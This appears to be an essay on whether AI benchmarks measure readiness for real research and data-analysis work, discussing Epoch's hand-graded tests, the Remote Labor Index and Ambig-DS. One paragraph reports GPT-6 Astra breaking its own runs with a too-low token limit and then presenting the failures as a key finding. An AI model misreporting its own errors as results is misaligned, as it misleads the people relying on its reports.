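*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch graded models' work against the standards it uses for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria.

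According to the paper, a 65% score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met mainly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Its report could still earn rubric points for clarity and sensible charts, even though the main conclusion was wrong.

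The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic, but it included too much information. An Epoch designer with the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

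*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

Grading by hand made it possible to include tasks that most benchmark makers would reject. But someone has to repeat the grading for every new model, and the results are based on few tasks and reflect the needs of one research group. In October, each model attempted each task only once, so a gap of a few points could easily have been luck.

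The finding that no model met the standard may partly reflect which tasks were kept. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready.

### Whether simpler tasks predict real performance

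Supporters of precise benchmarks can reply that a benchmark doesn't need to resemble real work. A school exam doesn't resemble most jobs, but its results may still help an employer choose between candidates. If simple tasks rank models correctly, benchmark makers could avoid most of the difficulty of building realistic ones.

The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence for this view. It tests agents on real freelance projects, including data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's work matched or beat the professional's on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Newer models have also done better on precise benchmarks, so the two kinds of score have risen together. However, part of the gain may come from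 better software around the models, and 15.8% is still far lower than most scores on precise tasks.

Precise tasks also seem useful for identifying weak models. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's October round, open-weight models struggled even on the clearly defined tasks, so a company could have ruled them out without testing their judgment.

The paired tasks in Ambig-DS allow a more direct comparison, because the same agents worked on precise and ambiguous versions of each task. The rank correlation between their scores on the two versions was about 0.87 when the agents could ask a question and about 0.67 when they couldn't. Guessing accounts for some of the difference. Both figures are rough because there were only five agents, but they suggest that scores on precise tasks can be a fair guide to scores on ambiguous ones if the agent gets the missing information.

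A benchmark can rank models correctly without showing how far the best one is from doing the job, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model's work is good enough to use. In Hong's test, even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index fell short of the standard for employees.

Simple tasks can even rank models in the wrong order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first of 13 models on *DSAEval*, and GPT-4o came last of seven in Hughes and Alexander's test of student projects. On *DSAgentBench*, however, GPT-4o succeeded more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its advantage probably came from operating the desktop within 15 actions rather than from better analysis. The result matters if the agent must operate a desktop, but it is weak evidence of which model would write the better report on the shop's customers.

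None of these comparisons tests the analyst's case directly. A direct test would need a set of real requests like the manager's, each in its original wording and in a precise version. Several models would attempt both versions. Experts would grade the open-ended reports without knowing which model wrote them, and a program would grade the precise answers. If both sets of grades ranked the models in the same order, even among the best models, benchmark makers could safely keep using the cheaper, precise version to choose between models. They would still need the original requests to find out how often the chosen model's report was good enough to send.
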